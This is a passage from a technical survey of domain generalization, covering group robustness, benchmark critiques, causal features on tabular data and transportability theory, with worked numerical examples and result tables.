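The average over the three environments also makes it hard to see what a method has achieved. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), adding an environment in which colour agreed with the label in 70% of images left a wide gap between performance in the worst environment and in the typical one, while adding one in which the relation between colour and label was already reversed nearly closed the gap.

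### WILDS and the distribution of errors

DomainBed's environments are mostly styles of picture. WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and others presented in 2021, collects data sets whose environments arose in practice, such as the hospitals that supplied tissue slides or the regions shown in satellite images. ERM did substantially worse in new environments than in familiar ones, and the existing methods the WILDS team tested, including IRM and group DRO, did not remove the gap. DomainBed later added two of the WILDS data sets, but submissions to the public WILDS leaderboard should use the official WILDS code, according to a copy of DomainBed's instructions on Ecosyste.ms.

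The WILDS data set iWildCam has pictures of 182 animal species from 243 cameras for training and 48 other cameras for testing. Eastwood and colleagues used it to examine the whole range of errors instead of the average. The table gives the test loss, where lower is better.

| Method | Average | Median camera | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
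| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| Quantile risk minimization | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |

The last row is their own method. It treats environments as random draws and minimizes the error level that a chosen share of them, here 90%, should stay at or below. In the hospital example, if nine in ten hospitals have a device with noise variance of at most 4, the rule (4X1 + X2)/5 has an error of at most 0.8 in those hospitals, while a rule using exposure alone has an error of 1 in every hospital. As the required share approaches 100%, the method approaches a rule with the same error in every environment, which under suitable conditions is the causal rule.

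Eastwood and colleagues concluded that domain generalization had probably been making progress that average scores did not show. Their results give little support for IRM, however, which beat ERM at the 90th percentile but did worse on average, at the median camera and at the worst camera. On a second WILDS data set, of molecules, the published percentiles for IRM and group DRO are identical to those for the cameras, evidently because of a copying error. The averages for the molecules were 0.051 for ERM and 0.073 for IRM.

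### Group robustness and the last layer

Group DRO, which Sagawa, Koh and two colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019, works best with more detailed information than the environment of each image. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of a label and a spurious attribute, such as cows on grass or cows on sand, and worst-group accuracy as the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Group DRO minimizes the largest average loss of any group:

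minimize over f: max over groups g of R_g(f)

Suppose a dataset has 90 cows on grass and 10 on sand, and 90 camels on sand and 10 on grass. A classifier that uses only the background is right on 90% of the images but wrong on every cow on sand and every camel on grass. If a classifier that uses the animal's shape is right on 85% of each group, ERM favors the background classifier because its overall accuracy is higher, while group DRO favors the shape classifier because its worst-group accuracy is higher.

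In DomainBed the groups are whole environments, which explains group DRO's poor results on Colored MNIST. When the reversed environment is held out, colour agrees with the label in most images of both training environments, so no reweighting of the two makes colour unreliable. Eastwood and colleagues measured 27.3% accuracy for group DRO in the reversed environment, about the same as for ERM. If the groups were combinations of colour and label, a rule that follows colour would fail completely on two of them, and group DRO would have to use the digit. But defining the groups this way requires knowing in advance that colour is the problem and recording it for every image.

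A large network that memorizes all its training images has no training error in any group, so there is no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the method with strong regularization, which keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly.

In 2022 Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson found that a much simpler procedure often works as well. They trained a network by ERM, kept all its layers except the last, and retrained the last layer on a small set of images in which the spurious attribute did not predict the label. The earlier two-input version of Colored MNIST shows why this can succeed. The best rule for the pooled data gives the digit a weight of about 0.29 and colour a weight of 0.60, so ERM uses the digit but gives it too little weight. Refitting the weights on images where colour is uninformative gives 0.5 for the digit and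 0 for colour, which is the invariant rule.

This finding weakens one argument for IRM, which focuses on learning a new representation. If ordinary training already extracts the useful features, only the way the network combines them needs correcting. However, the procedure needs some data in which the spurious correlation is absent, while domain generalization assumes that no data from the new environment are available. The procedure also cannot recover a feature that the network never learned.

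### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shifts

Invariance methods are meant for cases in which some relation between input and label changes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven data sets with such a change. In the others, the environment changes how the images look but not what they show, so a sketch of a dog is still labeled "dog". Li and colleagues call this a diversity shift, and they call a change in the association between a feature and the label a correlation shift. Under a pure diversity shift, P(Y|X) stays the same, so a flexible network trained by ERM doesn't have to unlearn a false relation and mainly needs features that work for unfamiliar images.

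Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks do not change spurious correlations enough to harm a model that relies on them, so success on these benchmarks doesn't measure the benefit of removing such correlations. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark is a suitable test only if the non-causal correlations reverse in the new environment or at least become much noisier.

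In the hospital example, the rule that ERM learns from A and B has a lower error than exposure alone when the variance of the device's noise is below 6. ERM would therefore rank first on a benchmark with a test hospital where the variance is 5, even though the device is noisier there than in either training hospital. If the test hospital were C, where the variance is 100, ERM would fail badly.

A benchmark can fail this condition without anyone noticing, so Salaudeen and colleagues suggest checking how networks' accuracy on new images from the training environments relates to their accuracy in the test environment. On many benchmarks, networks with higher accuracy on the first also have higher accuracy on the second, a pattern called accuracy on the line because a plot of the two looks like a rising line. If relying on a spurious correlation raised accuracy in the training environments and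 lowered it in the test environment, the points should not lie on such a line. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that a benchmark meeting their conditions has no strong positive correlation between the two accuracies, and report that most leading benchmarks do have one.

Researchers had often taken accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models that score better in training also score better elsewhere, as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Choosing only benchmarks without this pattern would not refute that. Such benchmarks can measure how well a method removes a spurious correlation, but not how often a user will meet one. Choosing them also favours invariance methods by design, because it excludes data sets where a better training score reliably carries over.

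Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the rising line can result from pooling different kinds of test images. Suppose that 80% of the test cows stand on grass and 20% on a beach. Three successively better networks recognize 80%, 90% and 95% of the cows on grass, but 40%, 35% and 30% of those on the beach. Their overall accuracy rises from 72% to 79% to 82%, even though their accuracy on the beach falls. Their search procedure, OODSelect, found subsets of widely used benchmarks in which the line breaks down. Such a search can also find accidental patterns, so the evidence relies heavily on their finding that the images in these subsets have a common meaning.

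Specialized methods can fail to beat ERM even on the kind of shift they are designed for. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tests methods on Colored MNIST and two standard benchmarks for spurious correlation: Waterbirds, in which the background predicts the kind of bird, and CelebA, in which a person's gender predicts their hair colour. The training data included a few unlabeled target images. Most existing methods generalized poorly, and some did worse than ERM. Those that matched feature distributions often aligned backgrounds or colours instead of objects. The paper's own method, which prepares for a range of possible target distributions, beat ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on Colored MNIST. These gains suggest that there is much room to improve on ERM in such tasks, but the method's developers reported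 them, and the setting is easier than domain generalization, which provides no target images.

### Large pretrained models in 2026

Starting from networks pretrained on much broader data has raised scores more than any invariance penalty. On DomainNet, ERM with ResNet-50 reached about 41%. HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Domainnet*, a table of published results, lists scores of 62% to 65.5% for several methods that start from CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions. The networks and adaptation methods also differ, so not all of the gain is due to the training data.

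Images from the web include drawings and paintings, so it is also unclear whether a model pretrained on them is still generalizing to an unseen environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of the task does not address pretrained networks. The version published in 2024 recommends using networks pretrained without labels and testing each network on several environments instead of one. It also warns that, under DomainBed's rules, the choice of which hyperparameters to search can still leak information about the test data into results.

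*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (October 2026) compares ERM and IRM on a fixed pretrained network, so that only the training objectives differ. The two scored about the same, with 62.2% each on PACS, 74.3% and 74.5% respectively on VLCS, and 56.5% and 56.1% on Office-Home. The paper also introduces a causal method with reported gains of 2 to 4 points on these data sets. Each gain is larger than any method's gain over ERM on the same data set in the original DomainBed comparison, but the figures come from the method's own developers.

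Li and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models reduce the problem of diversity shift but do not solve correlation shift. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen likewise criticized the assumption that standard training on very large data sets ensures good performance in deployment. Better features may not be enough on Colored MNIST. Even if a network represented digit and colour perfectly, a last layer fitted to the two training environments would rely on colour, because colour predicts the label better there. Better features can remove the reason to rely on the background when the object's shape determines the label, as it does in a clear photograph of a cow.

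## Causal features on tabular data, 2024–2026

Survey answers and hospital records have named variables, so researchers can use them to directly test the older claim that a model restricted to the causes of its target transfers better. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested it on 16 tabular prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They worked at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, where Schölkopf's group had developed much of the theory. The first version of their paper was titled *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains*.

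### Sorting the features

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift in tabular data. In each task, the training and test data come from different groups of people or institutions. Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research, government sources and the advice of a medical practitioner.

They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and reverse causation is hard to argue for. The larger "arguably causal" set adds features that may affect the target but may also be affected by it, and features whose influence is plausible but uncertain. For diabetes, the causal features are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and strokes are anti-causal, since diabetes raises the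 risk of both.

The table describes four of the tasks. The last column gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for a rule that always predicts the most common answer.

| Task | Test group | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Fall for the constant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 7.71 |
| Diabetes | People who are not white | 25 | 17 | 4 | 4.70 |
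| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | 3.85 |
| Food stamps | East South Central states | 28 | 25 | 12 | 2.90 |

The strict sets leave out features that surely matter. For income, the strict set contains only age, sex, race and place of birth. It excludes education and occupation because income can also affect them. The theory guarantees stability only for a model that uses all the direct causes, so comparing the arguably causal features with all features is the fairer test of the theory.

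### Accuracy and its fall

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted decision trees, neural networks for tabular data, and methods designed for robustness, such as group DRO. They also ran five causal methods, including IRM, REx and the version of IRM with an information bottleneck. They gave each method 50 trials per task and chose its settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. In total, they trained 42,000 models for the main results.

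Allowing for statistical error, models with all features had the highest accuracy in and out of domain on all 16 tasks. Models with arguably causal features came second, and those with causal features came last. On seven tasks, the models with causal features did little more than predict the most common answer.

The drop in accuracy was no smaller with causal features either. It was significantly smaller with all features on seven tasks. Causal features did better only in predicting deaths in hospital, where their models predicted the most common outcome for everyone. On 15 tasks, the drop was indistinguishable between all features and the arguably causal ones.

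The size of the advantage varies greatly by task. Nastl and Hardt show their accuracies as plots, so the figures here are approximate. For income, the constant rule is right for a little under 70% of people in the training regions and about 60% in New England, while the best models reach roughly 80% in both. For diabetes, every approach is right for about 87% or 88% of white respondents and about 83% of the others, so the choice of features hardly matters.

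Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) later tried to explain the result in *When Shift Happens*. Their ICLR 2026 slides, *When Shifts Happen*, give an exact pair of accuracies for each method on each of the same three kinds of feature set. XGBoost uses boosted decision trees, and VREx is the variance form of REx.

| Method | Causal: in → out of domain | Arguably causal: in → out | All: in → out |
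|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2 → 69.9 | 84.8 → 76.7 | 85.2 → 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 80.5 → 69.7 | 81.9 → 73.8 | 83.6 → 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 → 69.6 | 83.8 → 73.5 | 78.4 → 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 → 61.2 | 68.2 → 63.0 | 71.2 → 64.9 |
| VREx | 54.4 → 56.6 | 62.3 → 63.5 | 59.7 → 63.1 |

All five methods did better out of domain with all features than with only the causal ones, by 2.7 to 7.1 points. Three did slightly better still with the arguably causal set. The results have no error bars, and scores with the two larger sets mostly differ by around a point or less. Most of the gain therefore comes from adding features that are probably causes but that a cautious researcher would leave out. IRM lost fewer points than XGBoost between domains, but only because it was much less accurate to begin with.

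### Causal methods and causal discovery

The five causal methods need at least two training domains with enough data, which only eight of the tasks provided. They did not improve on standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight. Their accuracy usually fell between that of standard models trained on the causal features and that of standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have extracted something similar to the hand-picked causes, or may have had little predictive power. The choice of settings also matters, because Nastl and Hardt used validation on the training domains, and IRM fails on Colored MNIST under that rule.

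Automatic searches for causes did no better. Invariant causal prediction could be run on six tasks and found causes for one, unemployment. One of the two features it selected was whether the person had worked in the previous week, which is a result of unemployment. On four of the other five tasks, its test rejected every set of features it tried. Of two older algorithms that infer graphs from conditional independences, one found causes on four of 14 tasks and the other on one. Both listed high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes.

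Nastl and Hardt also checked whether their results depended on how they had sorted the features. They removed features from the causal sets one at a time, added features to the arguably causal sets one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets on each of 14 tasks. Only one task had subsets that clearly beat the full set of features. That task is to predict whether a pupil answers a question correctly, and the better subsets all lacked the feature recording which skill the question tests. This feature is one of the clearest causes in the study, but the mix of skills differs greatly between schools.

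### Did the causal features have a stable relation to the target?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that Nastl and Hardt's study does not show that causal prediction fails. They examined the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models: income, public health insurance and voting. After their experiments, Nastl and Hardt had measured how much each feature's relation to the target differed between domains. It differed most for many features they had classed as causal or arguably causal, such as race and place of birth for income, and barely differed for many of the others. Since a causal mechanism should stay the same across domains, Machlanski and colleagues infer that the features were misclassified or that unmeasured variables affect both them and the target. In their view, the study shows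 instead that the assumptions of causal prediction do not hold on these data.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the plots are weak evidence for it. They treat each feature separately, and a single cause's relation to the target can change even when the mechanism doesn't. If people born abroad have different occupations in New England than elsewhere, the relation between birthplace and income differs there, even if income depends on birthplace and occupation in the same way everywhere. The measure is also hard to interpret because its values for whole tasks range from 0.01 to about 47 billion.

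The design of the tasks gives a stronger reason to doubt the assumptions. In the hypertension task, models are trained on people of normal weight or less and tested on people who are overweight or obese. Obesity raises the risk of high blood pressure, as Nastl and Hardt note, but the features do not include weight. The unemployment task similarly divides people by education and leaves education out of the features. In such tasks, a direct cause of the target differs between the domains and is missing from the features, so we should expect the probability of the target given the remaining causes to change. The guarantee that causal predictors have the smallest worst-case error then does not apply. The many rejections by invariant causal prediction fit this explanation, although with very large samples the test will also reject a set because of small errors in the assumed form of the relation.

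Nastl and Hardt would accept much of this. They write that their findings do not contradict the theory, and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. They cite Cartwright's view that causal regularities are often narrower than people suppose, and give the example of smaller classes, which improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California. The disagreement is mainly about the burden of proof. Nastl and Hardt think advocates of causal methods should produce real data sets where the methods succeed. Machlanski and colleagues think selecting features is too narrow a use of causal theory.

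### Hidden causes that differ between domains

Reddy and colleagues blame unmeasured variables that affect both the features and the target and whose distribution differs between environments. A small example shows how much harm they can do. Let U be a hidden variable that equals 0 in one region and 10 in another, and let

X := N_X − U
Y := X + 3U

where N_X has mean zero and variance 1. Within each region, Y rises by 1 for each unit of X. The region with the larger U has lower values of X and higher values of Y, however, so a regression on the pooled data has a slope of about −1.9. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. In a simulation with the same kind of reversal, Reddy and colleagues found that ordinary regression learned the wrong sign, and that IRM, VREx and group DRO behaved similarly.

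They propose that the model should learn how the relation differs between environments. In the example, the average of X in a region is −U, so Y equals X minus three times that average, and a model given both values can predict Y exactly in any region. Marginal transfer learning uses the same idea. Other features can stand in for the hidden variable even if they do not affect the target. In Nastl and Hardt's study, removing marital status, the survey year or the type of health insurance worsened income predictions in New England. They suggest these features carry information about a person's economic situation.

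Reddy and colleagues support their proposal with a formula based on mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let φ(X) be the features a model computes, Ŷ its prediction and E the environment. The prediction depends only on φ(X), so

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

The last term is the information about Y that the features contain but the prediction discards. They prove that, when X and Y share a hidden cause and one also affects the other, I(φ(X); Y) can be replaced by I(φ(X); Y | E), the information that the features give about Y within an environment. A model should then learn as much as possible about the relation between X and Y in each environment.

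The theorem needs some further condition. Suppose a hidden variable adds 100 to both X and Y in one hospital and nothing in another, and X hardly affects Y. In the pooled data, X predicts the hospital and therefore roughly the value of Y, but within a hospital it predicts almost nothing about Y, so the two quantities differ greatly. The measurements are also mixed. Across the five methods in the slides' table, the "sign consistency" score, on which higher is better, was between 0.64 and 0.89 for the information within environments but only between 0.17 and 0.44 for the discarded information.

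### Why effects of the target can help

Nastl and Hardt found that on the five tasks with anti-causal features, models using only those features did no better in domain than the constant rule, and did extremely badly out of domain on two. But adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy on all five.

The example of exposure X1, severity Y and device reading X2 shows how both can be true. The best slope on the reading alone depends on a hospital's usual severity, but the exposure already provides that information to a model that uses both. So if every hospital's device is as good as hospital A's, the rule (X1 + X2)/2 is best everywhere, with half the error of using exposure alone.

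An effect also carries information about causes that nobody recorded. Suppose that patients in a new hospital smoke more, which raises their severity by 2 at any given exposure. The prediction X1 stays the same, so its error rises from 1 to 1 + 2² = 5. The device reading rises by 2 along with severity, so the prediction (X1 + X2)/2 rises by 1, and its error rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 1² = 1.5. The rule that uses an effect is more accurate here and its error also rises by less, which is the pattern in Nastl and Hardt's results.

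### When the causal model would win

For a model restricted to causes to win, its features must include the important causes, the target must depend on them in the same way in the new domain, and the relation between the target and the other features must change a great deal. The example shows how large the last change must be. Let τ be the variance of the noise in severity and s₀ the variance of the device's noise in training. The best training rule puts a weight of b = τ/(τ + s₀) on the reading and the rest on exposure. If the device's noise variance becomes s, the rule's error is

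(1 − b)²τ + b²s

This exceeds τ, the error of exposure alone, only if s is greater than 2s₀ + τ. If both training variances are 1, the device's noise variance would have to more than triple before dropping the reading reduced the error.

Machlanski and colleagues simulated a more drastic change, with

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r holds the other features, and the noise has variance 1. They trained with s = 1. The model with all features won when s was still 1 in the test data, and the model with x alone won when s was −1. If x and r are independent and B is the variance of b · r, the errors are 1 + (1 − s)²B for the full model and 1 + s²B for the causal one, so the causal model wins whenever s falls below one half. The equation makes y depend on r, however, so r would count as a cause of y in a structural causal model. The simulation therefore shows the benefit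 of dropping an unstable feature, which may or may not be a cause.

Nastl and Hardt ran simulations in which they shifted causes, effects, hidden common causes and the target by increasing amounts. The model with all features performed best except under strong shifts that acted only on the effects. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes another case, in which the correlations among the features changed. A model with causal constraints had a higher error than an unconstrained one on data like the training data, but a lower error after the change.

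Nastl and Hardt mention a medical example that comes close to meeting all these conditions. In the 1990s, researchers trained models on hospital records to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home. Patients with asthma had a lower risk of death in those records because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model that learned this relation would have recommended sending them home without the treatment that had kept their risk low.

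## What learning methods took from transportability theory, 2012–2026

The model that would have sent asthma patients home failed because it did not account for how doctors decide who gets intensive care. In a selection diagram, an arrow would show that this decision affects who survives, and an S-node would show that doctors elsewhere may decide differently. Most methods for learning from several environments do not use these diagrams, although some of the methods' developers knew of transportability theory almost from its beginning.

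### Citations and stated differences

Schölkopf and colleagues cited Pearl and Bareinboim's first paper on transport in 2012, a year after it appeared, but did not build on it. An earlier version of their 2012 paper had also come out in 2011, and they credited its main ideas to other work. Storkey had already pointed out that causal direction matters when transferring knowledge between data sets, and a 2007 paper by Lemeire and Dirkx had inspired their assumption that mechanism and input are independent.

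Transportability theory does not cover the case where a function stays the same while its noise changes. Suppose that Y := 2X + N_Y in two laboratories, and that the noise has variance 1 in one and 4 in the other. The selection diagram must have an S-node at Y, and it cannot record that the slope is 2 in both places. A researcher with only the diagram has to treat the whole relation between X and Y as unknown in the second laboratory, even though knowing that only the noise changed would be enough to go on predicting 2X.

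In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues reviewed four ways of learning from several environments but did not consider transport formulas. Their objection to invariant causal prediction, that no meaningful causal graph connects pixels, applies even more strongly to selection diagrams, which researchers have to draw in advance. They also favored invariance because it is "a statistically testable quantity that we can measure to discover causation."

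Pearl and Bareinboim, by contrast, hold that nobody can deduce causal assumptions from non-experimental data, so investigators must defend them on scientific grounds. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) agree that no amount of source data can show whether a relation will hold in the target environment. Transportability theory and invariance methods therefore both need an assumption about the target. In transportability theory, the investigator lists the mechanisms that may differ. Users of invariance methods usually assume that the target differs from the sources only in ways that the sources differ from one another.

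### The two approaches compared

| | Transportability theory | Invariance methods |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | The investigator supplies it | Usually not needed |
| Differences between environments | The investigator marks them on the graph | The algorithm looks for their effects in the data |
| Usual goal | The effect of an intervention | A prediction |
| Source data | One source can be enough | Labeled data from at least two sources |
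| Target data | Often needed, but without an experiment | Usually none |
| Result | An exact formula, or a proof that none exists | A predictor, with a worst-case guarantee if the invariance extends to the target |

With Pearl and Bareinboim's procedures, an investigator can determine whether transport is possible before anyone collects data. In the hospital example, one who knows the graph, and knows that only exposure and the device vary, can choose the rule X1 with data from hospital A alone. Invariant causal prediction needs data from hospital B as well, but not the graph.

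Kostin and colleagues describe invariance as a special case of transportability. If P(Y|X_S) is the same in the source and the target, the transport formula is just the relation estimated in the source. Other transport formulas, such as the Bayes' rule correction for the flu epidemic, combine source and target data, so they also cover relations that change in a computable way. A method that uses only constant relations would discard the cough as a predictor.

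### Graph surgery

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria used selection diagrams to train predictors. Their graph surgery estimator, published in 2019, needs data from a single source and a diagram that shows which mechanisms may change. It predicts as if someone had intervened on the variables with unstable mechanisms, removing the arrows into them.

In a medical example like theirs, a doctor wants to estimate the probability of lung cancer T from chest pain C and aspirin use A. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking K, which the records omit, raises the risk of cancer and makes doctors more likely to prescribe aspirin. Hospitals differ in their prescribing habits, so the S-node points to A.

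Only the empty subset of the inputs has a stable relation to cancer. Aspirin use is a collider between the hospital's habits and smoking, so conditioning on it connects the hospital to cancer. Conditioning on chest pain does the same, because aspirin affects pain. A model restricted to an invariant subset could therefore only give every patient the same probability of cancer.

Setting A by intervention cuts its links to smoking and to the hospital's habits. Aspirin use then says nothing about smoking, and two rules of probability give

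P(T|do(a), c) = P(T) P(c|T, a) / Σ_t P(t) P(c|t, a)

Every term on the right comes from the source data, although nobody recorded smoking.

Suppose that half the patients smoke, and that 40% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers have cancer, so P(T) is 0.25. Among aspirin users, 60% of those with cancer and 20% of those without have chest pain. The source hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of nonsmokers, so 34% of its aspirin users have cancer. The table shows the true probability of cancer for an aspirin user with chest pain under three prescribing habits.

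| Who gets aspirin | True probability | Ordinary model from the source | Graph surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of smokers, 20% of nonsmokers (source) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| The same share of both groups | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 20% of smokers, 80% of nonsmokers | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Graph surgery is less accurate than the ordinary model in the source hospital and more accurate in the other two. This stability depends on the graph, so an error in the graph can undo it. If a new hospital also has more smokers, P(T) is higher there and the formula gives the wrong answer. In larger problems the estimator searches over sets of variables to condition on, checks whether the source data determine each resulting distribution, and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out source data.

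### From exact formulas to bounds

In 2019, Juan Correa and Bareinboim addressed the general problem of when an investigator can compute a distribution in the target from full source data and observations of only some target variables. Their procedure finds a formula whenever the diagram permits one, and so does for statistical relations what the sID algorithm had done for causal effects.

In 2024, Kasra Jalaldoust and Bareinboim moved closer to domain generalization with transportable representations, which are functions of the inputs for which the sources determine the distribution of the label in the target. They characterized these representations given the graph. They also proved that certain invariances in the source data can replace the graph, which connects the theory to methods such as invariant causal prediction. Knowing the graph does not always single out one set of inputs, because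 with hidden common causes, d inputs can have as many as 2^(d/4) largest invariant subsets, or 1,024 for 40 inputs.

Often the sources and the diagram do not determine the answer, and the original theory then establishes only that transport is impossible. In the same year, Jalaldoust, Alexis Bellot and Bareinboim developed partial transportability, which computes the range of answers that remain possible, such as the possible values of a classifier's error in the target. They also proposed Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), a training procedure that looks for the classifier with the smallest worst-case error over that range.

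### A stable mechanism without a stable predictor

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, extend this approach to pretrained networks. They argue that invariant causal prediction and IRM require too much, because when a hidden variable affects both the inputs and the label, the relation between them can change in every domain even though the mechanism that produces the label stays the same.

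In their example, people on several panels answer moral questions. One question is whether to use a drug that raises intelligence if testing it might permanently harm a volunteer. The answer depends on the question X and on the person's values U, which nobody records. For each panel,

P(y|x) = Σ_u P(u|x) P(y|x, u)

The abduction term, P(u|x), estimates who answered, and the deduction term, P(y|x, u), predicts what such a person would say. Only the abduction term changes between panels.

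Suppose that 90% of people who judge by outcomes would use the drug, as would 20% of people who follow rules. If 80% of a panel's respondents judge by outcomes, 76% of its answers are yes. If only 30% do, the share of yes answers is 41%. The first panel's data contain only the 76%, which other combinations would also produce. Half the respondents might always say yes, and the other half might say yes 52% of the time. If the first group's share then fell to 30%, 66% of answers would be yes. The source data therefore limit the possible share of yes answers in a new panel but don't determine it.

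To search the possibilities, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim assume that both terms are simple linear readouts of a pretrained network's features. A "transplant" changes the part of the features that carries information about U and leaves the part used for deduction unchanged. In each round of training, an optimization program acts as an adversary and constructs a target distribution that fits the source data but on which the current classifier does badly. The learner then retrains to minimize its largest error over all the distributions constructed so far. Training stops when that error levels off.

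They prove that the result has the smallest possible worst-case error, given unlimited source data, perfect optimization, and transplanted features that match inputs that occur in the target. Nobody can check this last condition without target data, though the guarantee weakens gradually if it holds only approximately.

The table gives test accuracies in percent. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim chose the settings on held-out images from the training environments and took the figures for the other methods from the published DomainBed results.

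| Data | ERM | Best of 13 other methods | CRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, reversed environment | 10.0 | 10.5 | 76.0 |
| Colored MNIST, average | 51.5 | 56.2 | 73.5 |
| PACS, average | 85.5 | 86.3 | 84.6 |
| Office-Home, average | 66.5 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

The 76.0% is about as high as a rule based on the digit can reach. Li and colleagues had already reported a good result without test images, 69.7%, in 2022. On PACS, CRO did slightly worse than ERM. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that a change from photograph to sketch alters how the label depends on the image, which breaks their main assumption. The gain on Office-Home is modest, and because they did not rerun the other methods, differences in the starting networks could account for some of it.

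Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also built a data set from the moral example, with 680 dilemmas that a Claude model answered while instructed to hold one of 27 combinations of values. The fitted models recovered the assumed structure, but the researchers had designed the data to have it, and they describe the test as a check of self-consistency.

### When a few labeled target examples exist

Julia Kostin and Fanny Yang of ETH Zurich brought the two schools together by working with Jalaldoust, Bareinboim and Samory Kpotufe of Columbia. They asked how much causal knowledge helps someone who has plenty of source data and a few labeled examples from the target.

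Their main example has two causes, X1 and X2, and two effects, X3 and X4:

Y := X1 + X2 + N_Y
X3 := Y + N_3
X4 := Y + N_4

All noise terms have variance 1. In the target, the averages of X1, X2 and X3 each rise by t beyond what the equations imply, while X4 keeps its mechanism. Rules trained on the source then have these errors in the target:

| Inputs used | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| X1 | 2 + t² |
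| X1, X2 | 1 |
| X1, X2, X4 | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

Suppose two sources differ only in X1. Invariant causal prediction then returns X1 alone, while IRM, risk extrapolation and group DRO return the rule with all four inputs. The error of both rules grows without limit as t increases. Someone with the full selection diagram would know that X1, X2 and X4 are safe together but would still not know the size of t, and the rule with all four inputs is better when t is below about 1.22.

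Labeled target examples can settle the choice. Let M be the number of candidate rules, n the number of target examples, and Δ the gap in target error between the best candidate and the others. Kostin and colleagues prove that their procedure can match the best candidate if, up to a constant,

Δ ≥ log(M)/n

The best candidate must have a low error, and the source data must be sufficient to estimate the candidates well. The inputs' distribution must not differ too much between source and target, and the number of target examples, n, must be at least roughly the number of inputs. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples can require a gap of about √(log(M)/n), where M is the number of candidates. With eight candidates and 100 target examples, the thresholds log(M)/n and √(log(M)/n) are about 0.02 and 0.14, ignoring constants.

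The procedure splits the target examples into two halves and fits an ordinary regression to the first. It drops every candidate whose predictions are too far from that regression's, and if none survives, it returns the regression. This guards against doing worse than ignoring the source data. It then uses the second half to combine the surviving candidates into a weighted average, drops those too far from the average, and repeats both steps until no more are dropped.

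Kostin and colleagues also prove a limit for two candidates that holds even with unlimited source data. If n is below about 1/Δ, then for every method there are problems where its excess error is at least Δ/8 with at least a fixed probability. Causal knowledge that supplies the two candidates then helps little in choosing between them. Kostin and colleagues leave open whether the log(M) factor is necessary for more candidates.

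In the example, the gap Δ between the safe rule and the rule with all four inputs is t²/9 − 1/6 for large t. Its inverse, 1/Δ, is about 47 at t = 1.3, 12 at t = 1.5 and 1.2 at t = 3, so a few examples are enough to detect large shifts. Near t = 1.22 the two rules are hard to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one adds little error. The simulation results were consistent with this. With four target examples, the procedure did worse than the safe rule at medium shifts, especially when it started with more candidates. Eight examples reduced this error. At large shifts it reached the safe rule's error of 1/2 even when it started with all 16 subsets of the inputs.

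Knowing the graph and the shifted mechanisms may not rule out any candidate subset of inputs. Kostin and colleagues construct linear models in which each of the 2^d subsets of d inputs is the best choice for some possible target. In another construction, all but one of the inputs are causes of Y and only one mechanism shifts, but at least 2^(d−1) + 1 candidates remain.

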